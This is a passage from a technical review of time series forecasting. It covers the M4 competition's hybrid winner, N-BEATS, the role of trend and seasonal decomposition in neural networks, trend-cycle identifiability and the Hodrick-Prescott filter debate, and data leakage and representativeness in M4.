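Each monthly series has fourteen parameters of its own: two smoothing weights and twelve starting seasonal factors. The 48,000 monthly series therefore have 672,000 in total. Smyl fitted them together with the network's weights by gradient descent. Gradient descent calculates how a slight increase in each parameter would change the forecast error, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

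In the example, suppose next December's sales are 260. On the network's scale the right answer was log(260/245.3) = 0.058, so the forecast of 0.080 was 0.022 too high. The error would have been smaller if the network had predicted less growth, if a smaller α had left the level closer to 200, or if β had been smaller. Gradient descent slightly adjusts the network, α and β. Training therefore favours smoothing weights that lead to accurate forecasts over the whole 18 months once the network has added its trend, whereas ordinary Holt-Winters software usually chooses the weights that minimise errors one step ahead.

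The training loss gives slightly more weight to forecasts that are too high than to those that are too low, with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 for monthly data. This offsets a bias seen in earlier tests, where forecasts were too high on average after conversion from logarithms.

The common alternative is to decompose each series first and train the network on the result. Smyl objects that the quality of such a decomposition is "likely to be worst near the end of the series", where it matters most for the forecast. A centred moving average, for example, cannot cover the last six months of a monthly series, so the software must use an asymmetric average or an extrapolation there. Exponential smoothing uses only past values at every date, so the network trains on levels computed in the same way as the level its forecasts start from.

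Before M4 he had also tried the alternative, preparing M3 data for neural networks with STL, a standard method that uses local regressions to separate a series into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder. The networks beat classical statistical methods on the yearly series but not on the monthly ones, and he concluded that STL "clearly" did not work well. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because his own extensions of Holt's and Holt-Winters smoothing beat his networks in every category of M3, including the yearly data, which had no seasonality to remove. The networks must therefore have had other weaknesses too.

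Joint fitting can also go wrong. On the daily and weekly data, where the winning entry did relatively poorly, the smoothing weights were still changing when training stopped. After the competition, Smyl tripled their step size, and accuracy rose to the level of the best benchmarks. *Fast ES-RNN* (2019) adapted the method for graphics processors and obtained similar results in far less time, so the method does not depend on one person's program.

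### Keeping the level smooth

For seasonal data, the training loss includes a penalty on abrupt changes in the level's growth:

- dₜ = log(ℓₜ₊₁/ℓₜ)
- penalty = c × the average of (dₜ₊₁ − dₜ)²

The constant c is 50 for monthly data, 80 for quarterly and 10 for hourly. A level that grows by a steady percentage adds nothing to the loss. With c = 50, a level that alternates between 100 and 101 adds 0.02, and one that alternates between 100 and 110 adds 1.8. For comparison, forecasts that miss by 12 per cent on average, as the monthly ones did, add about 0.06. A single permanent jump of 10 per cent in a series of 200 months adds about 0.005, so the level can still follow a real shift.

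The smoothness of the level affected accuracy substantially, although Smyl had expected it to matter mostly for appearance. His explanation is that when the level moves up and down with the seasons, part of the seasonal pattern stays in the network's inputs, and the network fits spurious patterns in it. When the level is smooth, the seasonal factors absorb the pattern and the network mainly fits the trend. He thinks the entry might not have won without the penalty.

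However, he does not report scores with and without the penalty, so the size of its effect is unknown. Changing c by half made little difference. The penalty also cannot explain the entry's accuracy on the yearly series, because the version of the model for those series did not use it.

### N-BEATS: the same data without prepared components

The M4 organisers took the winning entry as a sign that forecasting should move towards hybrids and combinations. Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019) set out to challenge that conclusion in *N-BEATS* with a network that receives each series without seasonal adjustment or scaling.

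N-BEATS is a chain of blocks. The first block receives a window of recent values, two to seven times as long as the forecast horizon, and produces a partial forecast and a reconstruction of the window. The next block receives the difference between the window and its reconstruction, and does the same. The final forecast is the sum of the partial forecasts.

In the generic version, thirty blocks learn whatever shapes reduce the error. The restricted version has three trend blocks followed by three seasonal blocks. With t running from 0 at the first forecast to just under 1 at the last, they can produce only these shapes:

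- trend: θ₀ + θ₁t + θ₂t², sometimes with a cubic term
- seasonal: a sum of terms aᵢcos(2πit) + bᵢsin(2πit)

The network chooses the coefficients from the window. Since the two groups of blocks have separate outputs, a user can plot the trend and the seasonal part of each forecast. These are the scores on the M4 test data, as OWA except in the last column:

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All series | sMAPE, all series |
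|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 winner | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.821 | 11.374 |
| N-BEATS, generic | 0.765 | 0.800 | 0.820 | 0.797 | 11.168 |
| N-BEATS, trend and seasonal | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.824 | 0.798 | 11.174 |
| N-BEATS, both versions averaged | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.795 | 11.135 |

Both versions beat the winner by about 3 per cent, more than the winner's lead over second place. The winner was still more accurate on some parts of the data, notably the monthly series in the micro category. Oreshkin and colleagues worked after the M4 outcomes were public, but they chose their settings on held-back training data and used one architecture for every frequency. Smyl designed a different network for each frequency and concedes that he probably fitted the designs too closely to his own tests.

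N-BEATS shows that a network trained on a collection as large as M4 can forecast well without smoothing equations. Comparing its scores with the winning hybrid's cannot establish that components reduce accuracy, because the two models differ in almost every respect.

The two versions of N-BEATS allow a closer comparison because they share the same training data, error measures, window lengths and averaging method, though the restricted version has far fewer blocks and reuses the same weights within each group. Their overall scores differ by 0.001. When Oreshkin and colleagues averaged 18 models instead of 180, the order reversed, with 0.803 for the generic version and 0.800 for the restricted one. Accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer either version.

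The restriction is looser than the block names suggest. The forecast horizon, rather than the calendar, sets the periods of the waves in the seasonal blocks. For monthly data the periods are 18, 9, 6, 4.5 months and so on, and none is 12. Together with a constant, the waves make 17 curves for 18 forecasts, enough to draw almost any shape over that span, including a trend. Equal accuracy therefore means that the forecast can be split into two labelled parts without losing accuracy, but it is weak evidence about the value of a seasonal component that repeats every year.

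A smaller test on held-back data compared models with two blocks each. Two trend blocks had an sMAPE of 11.57, two seasonal blocks had 11.19, and one of each had 11.04. Using both kinds reduced the error by a little over 1 per cent compared with seasonal blocks alone.

### Removing the seasonal pattern before training

Forecasters have disagreed since the 1990s about whether neural networks can learn seasonality on their own. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) tested this with dozens of network designs on six collections of series. It ran each design once with a fixed seasonal pattern removed by STL and once with the pattern left in, and took the median forecast from ten random starts each time. The sMAPEs below are for one design that did well overall.

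| Data | Pattern removed | Pattern left in |
|---|---|---|
| CIF, monthly banking and artificial series | 10.40 | 15.27 |
| M3, monthly | 14.44 | 17.97 |
| M4, monthly | 14.13 | 17.71 |
| Tourism, monthly | 21.12 | 25.24 |
| NN5, daily cash withdrawals | 21.54 | 22.66 |
| Wikipedia, daily page views | 46.54 | 46.12 |

Removing the seasonal pattern cut the error by about a fifth on the monthly M3 and M4 series. The gap on M3 was smaller when the best design with removal was compared with the best design without it, but the error was still 8 per cent higher without removal. On M4, only a few designs were run both ways because of the computing time. Across all designs, removal made no significant difference on NN5 and slightly worsened the forecasts on the Wikipedia data, which have little seasonality.

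The NN5 series are strongly seasonal, so their result needs another explanation. They all cover the same dates and have nearly the same weekly pattern, which a shared network can learn once and apply to every series. The M4 series start at unknown dates and have many different patterns. *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) also favoured removing the seasonal pattern in its tests, but expected this to be less necessary when the series have similar patterns or the network receives calendar information such as the day of the week. A third option is to leave the series as it is and supply the extracted pattern as an extra input. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Global Forecasting Models using Time Series Data Augmentation* (2020), whether removing the pattern or supplying it works better depends on how seasonal the data are.

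When these tests used STL, the software removed the seasonal pattern and also subtracted the latest trend value from each window, whereas without STL it only divided each series by its mean. Some of the gain on M3 and M4 may therefore come from better handling of the level.

Window length also matters. On NN5, leaving the seasonal pattern in raised the error by 22 per cent when the network received nine days at a time, but by only 5 per cent when it received seventy. This probably helps explain why N-BEATS did well on raw monthly data despite the results of these tests. Its windows covered three to ten and a half years, while the recurrent networks' windows covered less than two.

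Even with seasonality removed beforehand, the best of these networks had an sMAPE of 13.38 on the monthly series, compared with 13.08 for automatic ARIMA and 12.13 for the M4 winner. This is consistent with Smyl's case for fitting components and network together, but the winning entry also let the seasonal pattern change, penalised roughness in the level and averaged differently, so the gap cannot be put down to joint fitting alone.

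### Shared learning and averaging

A global method might beat a local one even if neither had components. The same 2019 tests include a direct check, using linear regressions that forecast each series from its own past values. The global version estimates one set of coefficients for all the series, and the local version estimates a separate set for each. With the longer of the two histories tested, sharing coefficients lowered the sMAPE from 56.75 to 47.47 on the Wikipedia data and from 14.93 to 14.36 on monthly M3. On monthly M4, it raised the error slightly, from 13.46 to 13.75.

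*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) is more favourable to sharing one model across series. On a sample of M4 series and several other collections, shared regressions matched or beat the leading local methods, and they beat them on yearly data. Accuracy generally improved as the regressions used more past values, and non-linear versions improved it further. A shared model has enough data to estimate many coefficients, so it can use a long history where a local model would overfit. This advantage requires no trend or seasonal component, and it probably explains part of the success of both the winner and N-BEATS.

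The effect of averaging is harder to isolate because both methods depend on it. Smyl saw no improvement beyond six to nine runs. In N-BEATS, going from 18 models to 180 lowered the generic version's OWA by less than 1 per cent. The 18-model ensemble had already beaten the M4 winner, so very large ensembles do not explain N-BEATS's lead. Neither result measures the gain from averaging the first few networks, which is usually most of the total gain.

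### Decomposition inside recent networks

Many newer networks split the series into components internally. *DST-Net* (2026) traces this practice to Autoformer, a 2021 network, and describes it as widely accepted. Most of these networks forecast long electricity, weather or traffic records, often hundreds of steps ahead, so their results may not apply to short economic series.

The most informative experiments remove only the decomposition from the network. In *Hyperbolic Time Series Forecasting with Learnable Decomposition and Manifold Dynamics* (2026), the benefit of decomposition depended on the data and the horizon. On air-quality records, it improved the version that forecasts all steps at once by 3.5 to 4.9 per cent at 96 steps and by 6.5 to 8.3 per cent at 720. *PPDL* (2026) reports a larger effect when forecasting the share of an app's users who return, which declines along a curve.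 Separating the trend reduced the percentage error by 19 per cent on average, and by 30 per cent for one app. A separate trend helps more when a network has to learn such a curve from noisy data than when the series barely move.

*Tailored Architectures for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) tested networks on artificial series with known structure. Networks with a decomposition step consistently did better than similar ones without it, most clearly when the series combined repeating patterns with a trend. The networks being compared also differed in other ways, so the comparison isolates the effect of decomposition less well than removing that step from a single network would.

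In *Revisiting the Seasonal Trend Decomposition for Enhanced Time Series Forecasting*, Panta, Yuan and colleagues (2026) added a moving-average decomposition to four existing networks, kept the input at 96 observations, and reduced the mean squared error on standard datasets by 7 to 16 per cent. But they also gave the trend a separate network and stopped normalising the seasonal part. The largest gain was for DLinear, which already separates out a trend, so decomposition alone cannot explain that gain. On river levels, the modified version of another network, PatchTST, had a higher squared error than the original at three of four forecast horizons. More elaborate decomposition methods did little better than the moving average, and one based on frequencies did much worse on electricity transformer data.

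The components may also differ in value. *ETSformer* (2022) builds level, growth and seasonal components into a network and tests removing each in turn. Removing the seasonal component raised the squared error on electricity use from 0.163 to 0.696, while removing growth raised it only to 0.167. However, the forecasts covered just 24 steps, and the network was designed to rely on every component, so removing one overstates how much worse a network designed without it would perform. *A Decomposition-based State Space Model for Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) found that accuracy on a single weather dataset fell most when it removed the branches that handle each component on its own time scale.

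Several of these papers, like Smyl, question decomposing a series in advance. *Seasonal Decomposition-Enhanced Deep Learning Architecture for Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) argues that the practice is of limited use in real forecasting because the future is unknown, and splits the series inside the network instead. *DecompNet*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, uses decomposition to improve a network that then forecasts without splitting its input, and reports gains even for leading models. If those gains hold more widely, explicit components may be useful mainly in training, and a forecaster who only wants accuracy could discard them afterwards.

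## Can a model forecast well if its components are wrong?

A forecaster can compare a forecast with what happened, but can't check a level or a slope this way because nobody observes them. Quite different components can also produce exactly the same forecasts, so a good score in M4 doesn't show whether the components behind it describe anything real.

### One set of forecasts, several decompositions

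Take an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with a coefficient of −0.5 on the past error and an error variance of 2:

- yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = uₜ − 0.5uₜ₋₁

The model gives the same forecasts as simple exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.5. Changes from one period to the next have variance 2 × (1 + 0.25) = 2.5, neighbouring changes have covariance −0.5 × 2 = −1, and changes further apart are uncorrelated. If the errors are normal, this variance and covariance, together with the past data, determine every forecast and prediction interval.

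Now split the series into a level and an irregular part, yₜ = ℓₜ + εₜ, where the level shifts by ηₜ each period. Let Q be the variance of ηₜ, R the variance of εₜ and C the covariance between the two in the same period. To match the data, they must satisfy

- Q + 2R + 2C = 2.5
- −R − C = −1

Adding twice the second equation to the first gives Q = 0.5. For R and C, the equations fix only the sum, R + C = 1. As Morley, Nelson and Zivot (2001) point out in *Why Are Beveridge-Nelson and Unobserved-Component Decompositions of GDP So Different?*, a draft of a paper they published in 2003, there are three unknowns and only two pieces of information. Each row of this table solves the equations:

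| Correlation between the two shocks | Variance of the level shock | Variance of the irregular part | Variance of the error in the current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single source of error) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 (independent shocks) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.42 | 0.92 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

In the first row, half of each error uₜ moves the level. The other half is the irregular part, which has variance 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The second row is the local level model from the first worked example.

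After the three observations in that example (104, 100 and 107), all four versions estimate the current level at 104 and forecast 104 for every later period, with the same intervals. They differ in how precisely the level can be known. It is exactly 104 in the first version, 104 plus or minus 1.4 in the second, and 104 plus or minus 2.4 in the last. More data would not help to choose between them.

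Holt-Winters smoothing has a more familiar version of the problem. In the earlier quarterly example, one observation raised that quarter's seasonal figure from 10 to 10.8 and left the other three unchanged. If the four figures summed to zero before, they now average 0.2, which is part of the level. Moving it there raises the level from 204 to 204.2 and lowers every seasonal figure by 0.2, so the 10.8 becomes 10.6 and the forecasts stay the same. Gómez (2013), in *The Relationship Between the Beveridge-Nelson Decomposition and Exponential Smoothing*, shows that the method itself puts part of the level into the seasonal figures, and proposes a seasonal equation that avoids this.

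### Defining the trend by the forecast

In 1981, Stephen Beveridge and Charles Nelson proposed a way around the ambiguity. They defined the trend as the forecast for the very distant future, minus the average growth between now and then. The cycle is the difference between the series and that trend. Economists use the word "cycle" for temporary deviations even when they don't repeat regularly.

Suppose a country's output grows by 1 per cent a quarter on average, and half of any extra growth carries over to the next quarter. If output grew by 2 per cent this quarter, the extra point should add 0.5 points next quarter, 0.25 the quarter after, and so on, for a total of one more point. The Beveridge-Nelson trend is the long-run forecast of output minus normal growth, so it is one point above current output, and the cycle (output minus trend) is −1. Many people would say that output is above trend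 after a quarter of unusually fast growth.

The definition requires only an ARIMA model and gives exactly one trend for each model. For the model in the table, the trend is 104, which is the flat forecast. Gómez shows that the usual additive exponential smoothing methods, including Holt's, are Beveridge-Nelson decompositions in another form, apart from the seasonal leak in Holt-Winters.

For US output, the Beveridge-Nelson method and structural models had given economists contradictory pictures for years. In the structural models most of the variation was a long, large cycle around a smooth trend, while Beveridge and Nelson's method put most of it in the trend. Morley and colleagues traced the conflict to one assumption, that shocks to the trend and shocks to the cycle are uncorrelated. They fitted a structural model to quarterly GDP from 1947 to mid-1998 with and without it:

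| | Uncorrelated shocks | Correlation estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Typical quarterly shock to the trend | 0.69% | 1.24% |
| Length of the cycle | 7.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Correlation between the shocks | 0 | −0.91 |
| Log-likelihood | −286.6 | −284.7 |

When the correlation was estimated from the data, the estimated cycle was practically identical to the Beveridge-Nelson one. The data can determine the correlation here because the cycle in this model depends on its own two previous values, which gives the series more measurable structure than pure noise would. *The Clark Model with Correlated Components* (Oh and Zivot, 2006) extended the result to a trend whose growth rate changes.

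A negative correlation makes economic sense. An invention such as the internet raises the output a country can eventually reach, but actual output takes time to catch up, so the trend jumps and the cycle falls. The statistical evidence is less convincing, because the test rejects zero correlation with a p-value of 0.048 and the confidence interval is wide. The 51 years of data barely favour a cycle of 2.4 years over one of 7.7 years.

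These two GDP models forecast differently. If output is 1 per cent higher than expected, the model with correlated shocks raises its long-run forecast by about 1.28 per cent, while the model with uncorrelated shocks can raise it by at most 1 per cent. Forecasts could therefore in principle help to decide between these two models, but not between the four versions in the first table.

We can't infer the correlation between the true trend and cycle shocks from the estimated components. The Kalman filter updates the trend and the cycle using the same forecast error, so in these models the updates to the two estimates are perfectly correlated even when the true shocks are assumed to be independent. Morley and colleagues note that this has often caused confusion.

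### Why the latest trend estimate changes

A filtered estimate of a component uses data up to the date in question, and a smoothed estimate also uses later data. In the worked example with independent shocks, the filtered level for period 2 is 101. In period 3, the observation is 107 and the filtered level is 104, which suggests that the level had already risen in period 2. The smoother moves the period 2 estimate halfway toward 104, to 101 + 0.5 × (104 − 101) = 102.5.

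In the single-error version, the level for period 2 stays at 101 regardless of later observations. The two versions therefore produce identical forecasts but different estimates of past levels. Gómez concludes that the single-error form is suitable for estimating current components, but that estimates based on the whole sample need several sources of error.

Even later observations don't fully correct an estimate of the level. In this example, with independent shocks, the variance of the error in the level is 0.5 at first and falls to 0.33 after many more observations. The variance of the revision is the difference, 0.17, so revisions reveal only a third of the original error variance.

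For economic policy the latest estimate matters most, and it is the least reliable. Central banks watch the output gap, the difference between output and its trend, to judge whether the economy is overheating. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, tested eight ways of estimating it for the United States from 1966 to 1997. They applied each method to the data as published in each quarter, then compared the results with estimates made from data published in early 2000. These are the results for five of the methods, with the first two columns in percentage points of output:

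| Trend | Standard deviation of final gap | Typical revision | Correlation, first and final | Wrong sign at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.87 | 5.12 | 0.89 | 49% |
| Straight line with a break in 1973 | 2.58 | 1.78 | 0.82 | 22% |
| Hodrick-Prescott filter | 1.65 | 1.83 | 0.49 | 41% |
| Random walk with drift, plus cycle | 2.37 | 2.78 | 0.89 | 42% |
| Changing slope, plus cycle | 2.17 | 1.82 | 0.77 | 34% |

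The revisions are about as large as the gaps. A policymaker using the Hodrick-Prescott filter would have been wrong about whether output was above or below trend in two quarters out of five. All eight methods also underestimated the gap around business cycle peaks, by 2.4 points on average for the Hodrick-Prescott filter.

More accurate published figures would not have solved the problem. For the last model in the table, a structural model with a changing slope, the typical revision was 0.66 points from corrections to the published figures, 0.37 from new parameter estimates and 1.44 from the arrival of later quarters. Two other models that used inflation to help locate the trend were no more reliable.

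The same structural model's standard errors did show how unreliable its estimates were. They implied a typical revision of 1.75 points, close to the actual 1.82, and the 95 per cent intervals for the gap were so wide that they included zero in virtually every quarter. The standard errors of the model with a random walk trend implied too small a revision, 1.88 points compared with an actual 2.79, probably because the model assumed a constant long-run growth rate and growth slowed during the period.

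*The Federal Reserve's output gap* finds that the staff's early estimates of the gap have not been too low on average since the 1980s, but revisions to those estimates are still as large as the gap itself.

### The dispute over the Hodrick-Prescott filter

Many economists estimate trends with the filter that Hodrick and Prescott proposed in *Postwar U.S. Business Cycles*, a paper that circulated from 1980 and appeared in a journal in 1997. It chooses the trend gₜ that minimises

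- Σ(yₜ − gₜ)² + λ × Σ((gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂))²

The first sum penalises distance from the data and the second penalises changes in growth. The trend is the series itself when λ = 0 and a straight line when λ is very large. The filter gives the same trend as the Kalman smoother in a structural model where the slope follows a random walk, the level has no shock of its own and λ is the ratio of the noise variance to the slope variance. Hodrick and Prescott set λ to 1,600 for quarterly data because they considered a 5 per cent deviation from trend and a change of an eighth of a percentage point in quarterly growth both moderately large, and (5 ÷ 1/8)² is 1,600.

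Hamilton (2018), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, makes three objections. The first is that the filter produces cycles in series that have none, as Cogley and Nason had shown in *Effects of the Hodrick-Prescott filter on trend and difference stationary time series*. Stock prices and consumer spending behave much like random walks, whose changes are unpredictable. After filtering, each seems easy to predict from its own past and from the other.

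The second objection is that the filter's trend depends on hindsight. The filter draws a nearly flat trend through the 2000s when it uses the whole history of US stock prices, so the crash of 2008 looks temporary. If it uses only the data available at each date, the trend falls with the crash, because the data for early 2009 do not yet include the recovery.

Hamilton's third objection is that a λ of 1,600 is far above his maximum likelihood estimates, which are 0.245 for GDP and less than 10 for all thirteen series tested.

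That last result is less damaging than it looks, because the estimate assumes that deviations from trend are unpredictable from one quarter to the next. Recessions last for several quarters, so under this assumption the trend has to absorb them. The low λ shows that the model behind the filter is wrong for GDP, which Hodrick and Prescott had already said. It also shows how forecasting and description can conflict. Maximum likelihood favors values of λ that give small one-step forecast errors, and the estimate here produces a trend that hardly differs from the data.

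Hamilton proposes regressing each value on a constant and the four values from eight to eleven quarters earlier, and treating the residual as the cycle. For a random walk, the cycle is then the change over two years.

Moura (2022), in a comment also titled *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, replies that Hamilton's method creates patterns too. Successive two-year changes share seven of their eight quarters, so in a random walk their correlation is 7/8, or 0.875. For stock prices and consumption, Moura finds correlations of 0.89 and 0.90 with Hamilton's method and 0.76 and 0.81 with the Hodrick-Prescott filter. Hamilton's trend also lags the data by two years, and the choice of two years is as debatable as the Hodrick-Prescott filter's smoothing parameter of 1,600. Using one year instead would halve the variance of the cycle in a random walk.

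Others defend or repair the Hodrick-Prescott filter. Phillips and Shi (2021), in *Boosting*, apply it repeatedly, each time to what the previous pass left over, until a stopping rule ends the process. They prove that in long samples this recovers random walks, steady growth and trends with breaks. Hodrick (2020), in *An Exploration of Trend-Cycle Decomposition Methodologies in Simulated Data*, compares the methods on artificial series that resemble US GDP. Hamilton's method came closer to the truth for a random walk and a simple ARIMA model, while the Hodrick-Prescott filter came closer for series with more complex trends and cycles.

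The choice therefore depends on what kind of series GDP is, and the data may not be enough to determine that. Hodrick generated 5,000 series, each 72 years long, from a model in which the average growth rate changes slowly. A standard test wrongly rejected such changes in all 5,000.

### What components are good for

Supporters of structural models don't defend them on forecast accuracy alone. According to Hodrick, Andrew Harvey and Albert Jaeger argued in 1993 that the smoothness of a trend should be estimated from the data. Their structural model produced a cycle much like the Hodrick-Prescott filter's for US output, but a different one for Austria. A structural model has an explicit variance for the slope, which an analyst can estimate, test or dispute. The filter fixes the ratio of the variances in advance, and many of its users may not know they are making an assumption.

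The state-space form also handles gaps well. Suppose the second of the three observations in the worked example is missing. The Kalman filter keeps the predicted level at 102 and increases its variance from 1 to 1.5. When 107 arrives, the gain is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 instead of the usual 0.5, so the level rises to 105. The smoother then estimates the missing value as 104. Simple smoothing with a fixed weight would give the new observation too little influence.

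Another use is to measure the effect of a known event, such as the seat belt law in Durbin's road casualty data. The analyst adds a step that is zero before the event and one afterwards, and estimates its size along with the components. The more the level moves by itself, the less precise the estimate is. With the variances from the worked example, the estimated step has a standard error of √1.5 = 1.22, even with unlimited data on both sides, because only observations near the event are informative. If the level never moved, fifty observations on each side would reduce the standard error to 0.2. An analyst who wrongly assumes a fixed level could therefore mistake ordinary drift for the effect of a law.

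Software can also search for unknown events. Pedregal's program uses a method developed by Harvey and Siem Jan Koopman. It looks for unusually large estimated shocks, adds a term to the model for each one, and drops the terms that turn out to be insignificant.

These uses do not require the true decomposition. All four versions in the first table would fill the gap with 104 and give the step a standard error of 1.22, because both answers concern the observed series. The choice matters when someone wants the component itself, such as a statistical office publishing a trend.

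M4 scored none of these uses, because the organisers compared only forecasts and intervals with later observations.

### What forecast accuracy can test

Forecasts can rule out components that affect the data. If successive changes in a series are positively correlated, a local level model with independent shocks is wrong, and its forecasts will tend to be less accurate. A model of hourly electricity load with no weekly pattern will forecast Sundays badly.

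The test is much weaker when the components differ but their sum is nearly the same. Suppose that, ignoring normal growth, today's output is 100 in two models. The first has a trend of 100 and no cycle, while the second has a trend of 98 and a cycle of +2 that shrinks by a tenth each quarter. Their estimates of the output gap differ by two points, which is a lot for a central bank. Yet their forecasts for the next quarter are 100 and 99.8, and even two years ahead they are 100 and 98.9.

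In Hamilton's regressions, two-year changes in US GDP typically miss their predicted value by 3.4 per cent. If the two models' forecasts always differed by 1.1 points and one model was right, it would take about 140 separate two-year periods, or 280 years, for the difference in squared error to reach two standard errors. A collection as large as M4 can show much sooner that one method is more accurate on average, but not which components are right for a particular series.

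A model can also forecast well when its components are wrong on purpose. Damping a trend or shrinking a seasonal pattern biases the estimate towards zero but often improves the forecast, so a forecaster may halve a slope without believing that the true slope is half as steep.

Someone who needs the component itself has to look for evidence other than forecast accuracy. Simulations like Hodrick's, where the true trend is known, show which methods recover which kinds of trend. Comparing revisions with the model's own standard errors, as Orphanides and van Norden did, shows whether those standard errors reflect the actual uncertainty. But small revisions are not enough to show that a component is right. In the single-error model, the level is never revised once the starting value is known, because of how the model defines the level, whether or not that definition suits the series.

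## Do the M4 findings hold for other data and newer methods?

M4 scored each method on one collection of series, from one forecast date per series. Retailers and power companies have different data, and new methods have appeared since 2018. In later contests, learning across series and averaging forecasts also worked well on retail and web data, while exponential smoothing had a more mixed record. The newest models' results on M4 are hard to interpret because some of those models were trained on M4 data.

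### Is M4 a fair sample?

The organisers called M3 and M4 "a good representation of the forecasting reality in the business world". In the study most often cited on this question, *Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality?*, Spiliotis, Kouloumos and colleagues (2020) describe each series by features such as the strength of its trend and seasonal pattern, then compare M4 with older collections. They find that many of the older collections differ from M4 and conclude that these may deviate from reality. But they use M4 to represent the real world, so their study can't show that M4 itself is representative.

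Practitioners had doubts. Fry and Brundage (2019), in *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, praised the contest but saw differences from the problems they worked on at Google. Darin and Stellwagen (2020), in *Forecasting the M4 competition weekly data*, describe how their program, Forecast Pro, won the weekly category, yet many of the weekly series were unlike those they usually meet in business. The critics had three main complaints:

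- Only 5 per cent of the series were weekly, daily or hourly.
- Entrants had no outside variables, such as prices and promotions.
- Entrants did not know which series belonged together, for example as products in the same department. A single product's sales may be too erratic to show a seasonal pattern that is obvious in the department's total.

Fry and Brundage suspected that the missing information explained the poor results of the pure machine-learning entries.

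The organisers accepted these criticisms and promised to include outside variables in the next competition. Petropoulos and Makridakis also replied that no competition can be perfect, and compared competitions to laboratory experiments, which are useful even though they don't reproduce the outside world. Critics and organisers later wrote a paper together (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021), in which they propose replacing the single contest with a forecasting "athlon" made up of several different ones.

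Forecast errors can differ greatly between datasets. *Learning from Forecasting Competitions* (Fildes, 2020) compares 1,476 daily M4 series with 2,000 daily retail series. Automatic exponential smoothing had a short-term sMAPE of 1.7 per cent on the M4 series and 11.1 per cent on the retail series. One day ahead, it beat the seasonal naive forecast by 15 per cent in M4 and by 27 per cent in retail. The ranking of methods was more stable, with ARIMA beating both ETS and Theta on both datasets. Fildes advises companies to use M4 to shortlist methods and then compare them on their own data.

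In *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, Bojer and Meldgaard (2021) compared the M4 data with data from six business contests. Most M4 series have a strong trend, and each value is close to the one before. The business series have weaker trends and are more irregular. In four of the six contests, more than 98 per cent of the series were intermittent, meaning they included periods with no sales or visits. M4 has no such series. The choice between a full, damped or halved trend, which matters a lot in M4, is therefore likely to matter less when forecasting a shop's daily sales over the next two weeks.

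### Leakage between series

The M4 training series end on different dates, which entrants did not know. Suppose one series records a share price in dollars up to 1 March, and another records the same price in euros up to 15 March. If the exchange rate barely moves, the second series shows roughly how the first will change over the next two weeks. Statisticians call this data leakage, because a real forecaster on 1 March could not have had that information.

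The University of Tartu team came second on the daily data largely by matching series in this way, as Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues (2020), in *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition*, explain. Their "correlator" works as follows:

1. Take the last 14 days of a series.
2. Search all the daily series for the 14-day stretch that correlates with it most strongly and has at least 14 more days after it.
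3. If the correlation is at least 0.9999, take those next 14 days and rescale them to the mean and spread of the original series.
4. Otherwise, use the median of five ordinary forecasts.

If the matching stretch has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, and the original has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 8, a value of 53 right after the match becomes 200 + 3 × 8/2 = 212. The correlator also rejects a match if the copied values vary much more than the recent past.

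These are the scores on the daily data, relative to repeating the last value:

| Forecast | OWA |
|---|---|
| Last value | 1.000 |
| Automatic ETS | 0.996 |
| Median of five methods | 0.995 |
| Comb | 0.979 |
| Tartu entry, as submitted | 0.930 |
| Tartu method without its two programming errors | 0.903 |
| The same, using only earlier data | 0.917 |

The corrected correlator found a match for 518 of the 4,227 series, and its OWA on those was 0.092. It thus removed about nine tenths of the error, which no ordinary method comes close to doing on largely financial data.

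When the organisers published the dates, the team found that the correlator had used data from the future in 26 per cent of its matches. But restricting it to past data raised the OWA only from 0.903 to 0.917, so most of the gain came from something else. Ingel and colleagues suspect faults in the original databases. They found one series that repeats itself, and another that can be cut into three large pieces and rearranged to match a different M4 series almost perfectly. They can't rule out that such faults explain all of the correlator's success.

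This affects the daily results much more than the overall ranking. Weekly, daily and hourly data together make up about 5 per cent of the weight in the OWA, so an improvement from 0.995 to 0.903 on the daily series lowers the overall score by less than 0.005. The correlator found matches for only 3 per cent of the monthly series, 2 per cent of the quarterly ones and 1 per cent of the yearly ones.

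Global methods may benefit from leakage in a less visible way. A network trained on some series that run to 2012 can learn how growth slowed after the financial crisis and use that to forecast a series ending in 2008, which a method fitted to one series at a time cannot do. Castle and colleagues raise this problem and suggest testing methods on simulated series that are independent of one another. It is unclear how much this leakage helped the winning hybrid or FFORMA in M4.

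### Moving the forecast date

Shared dates also help explain why rankings of methods on the yearly series can change when the forecast date moves. Real series go through the same recessions and recoveries, so a method that suits one of these periods does well on thousands of series at once. When Castle and colleagues repeated the exercise on 10,000 independent simulated series, the methods' relative accuracy was much more stable. The real collection is more than twice as large, so a shortage of series can't explain why its rankings are less stable.

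The earlier formula for averaging correlated forecasts, ρ + (1 − ρ)/n, shows how strong this effect can be. Here n is the number of series, and ρ is the correlation between any two series in one method's measured advantage over another. If ρ were only 0.01, a value chosen for illustration, the 23,000 yearly M4 series would be as informative as about 100 independent ones, and the 645 yearly M3 series as informative as about 87. A collection 36 times as large can therefore leave the ranking almost as uncertain.

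The choice of period also misled Castle and colleagues when they developed their own entry, Card. They withheld the last six values of the yearly training series, but those years were quite different from the six that the organisers scored. They give this difference as part of the reason for Card's disappointing yearly results.

### Business contests on Kaggle

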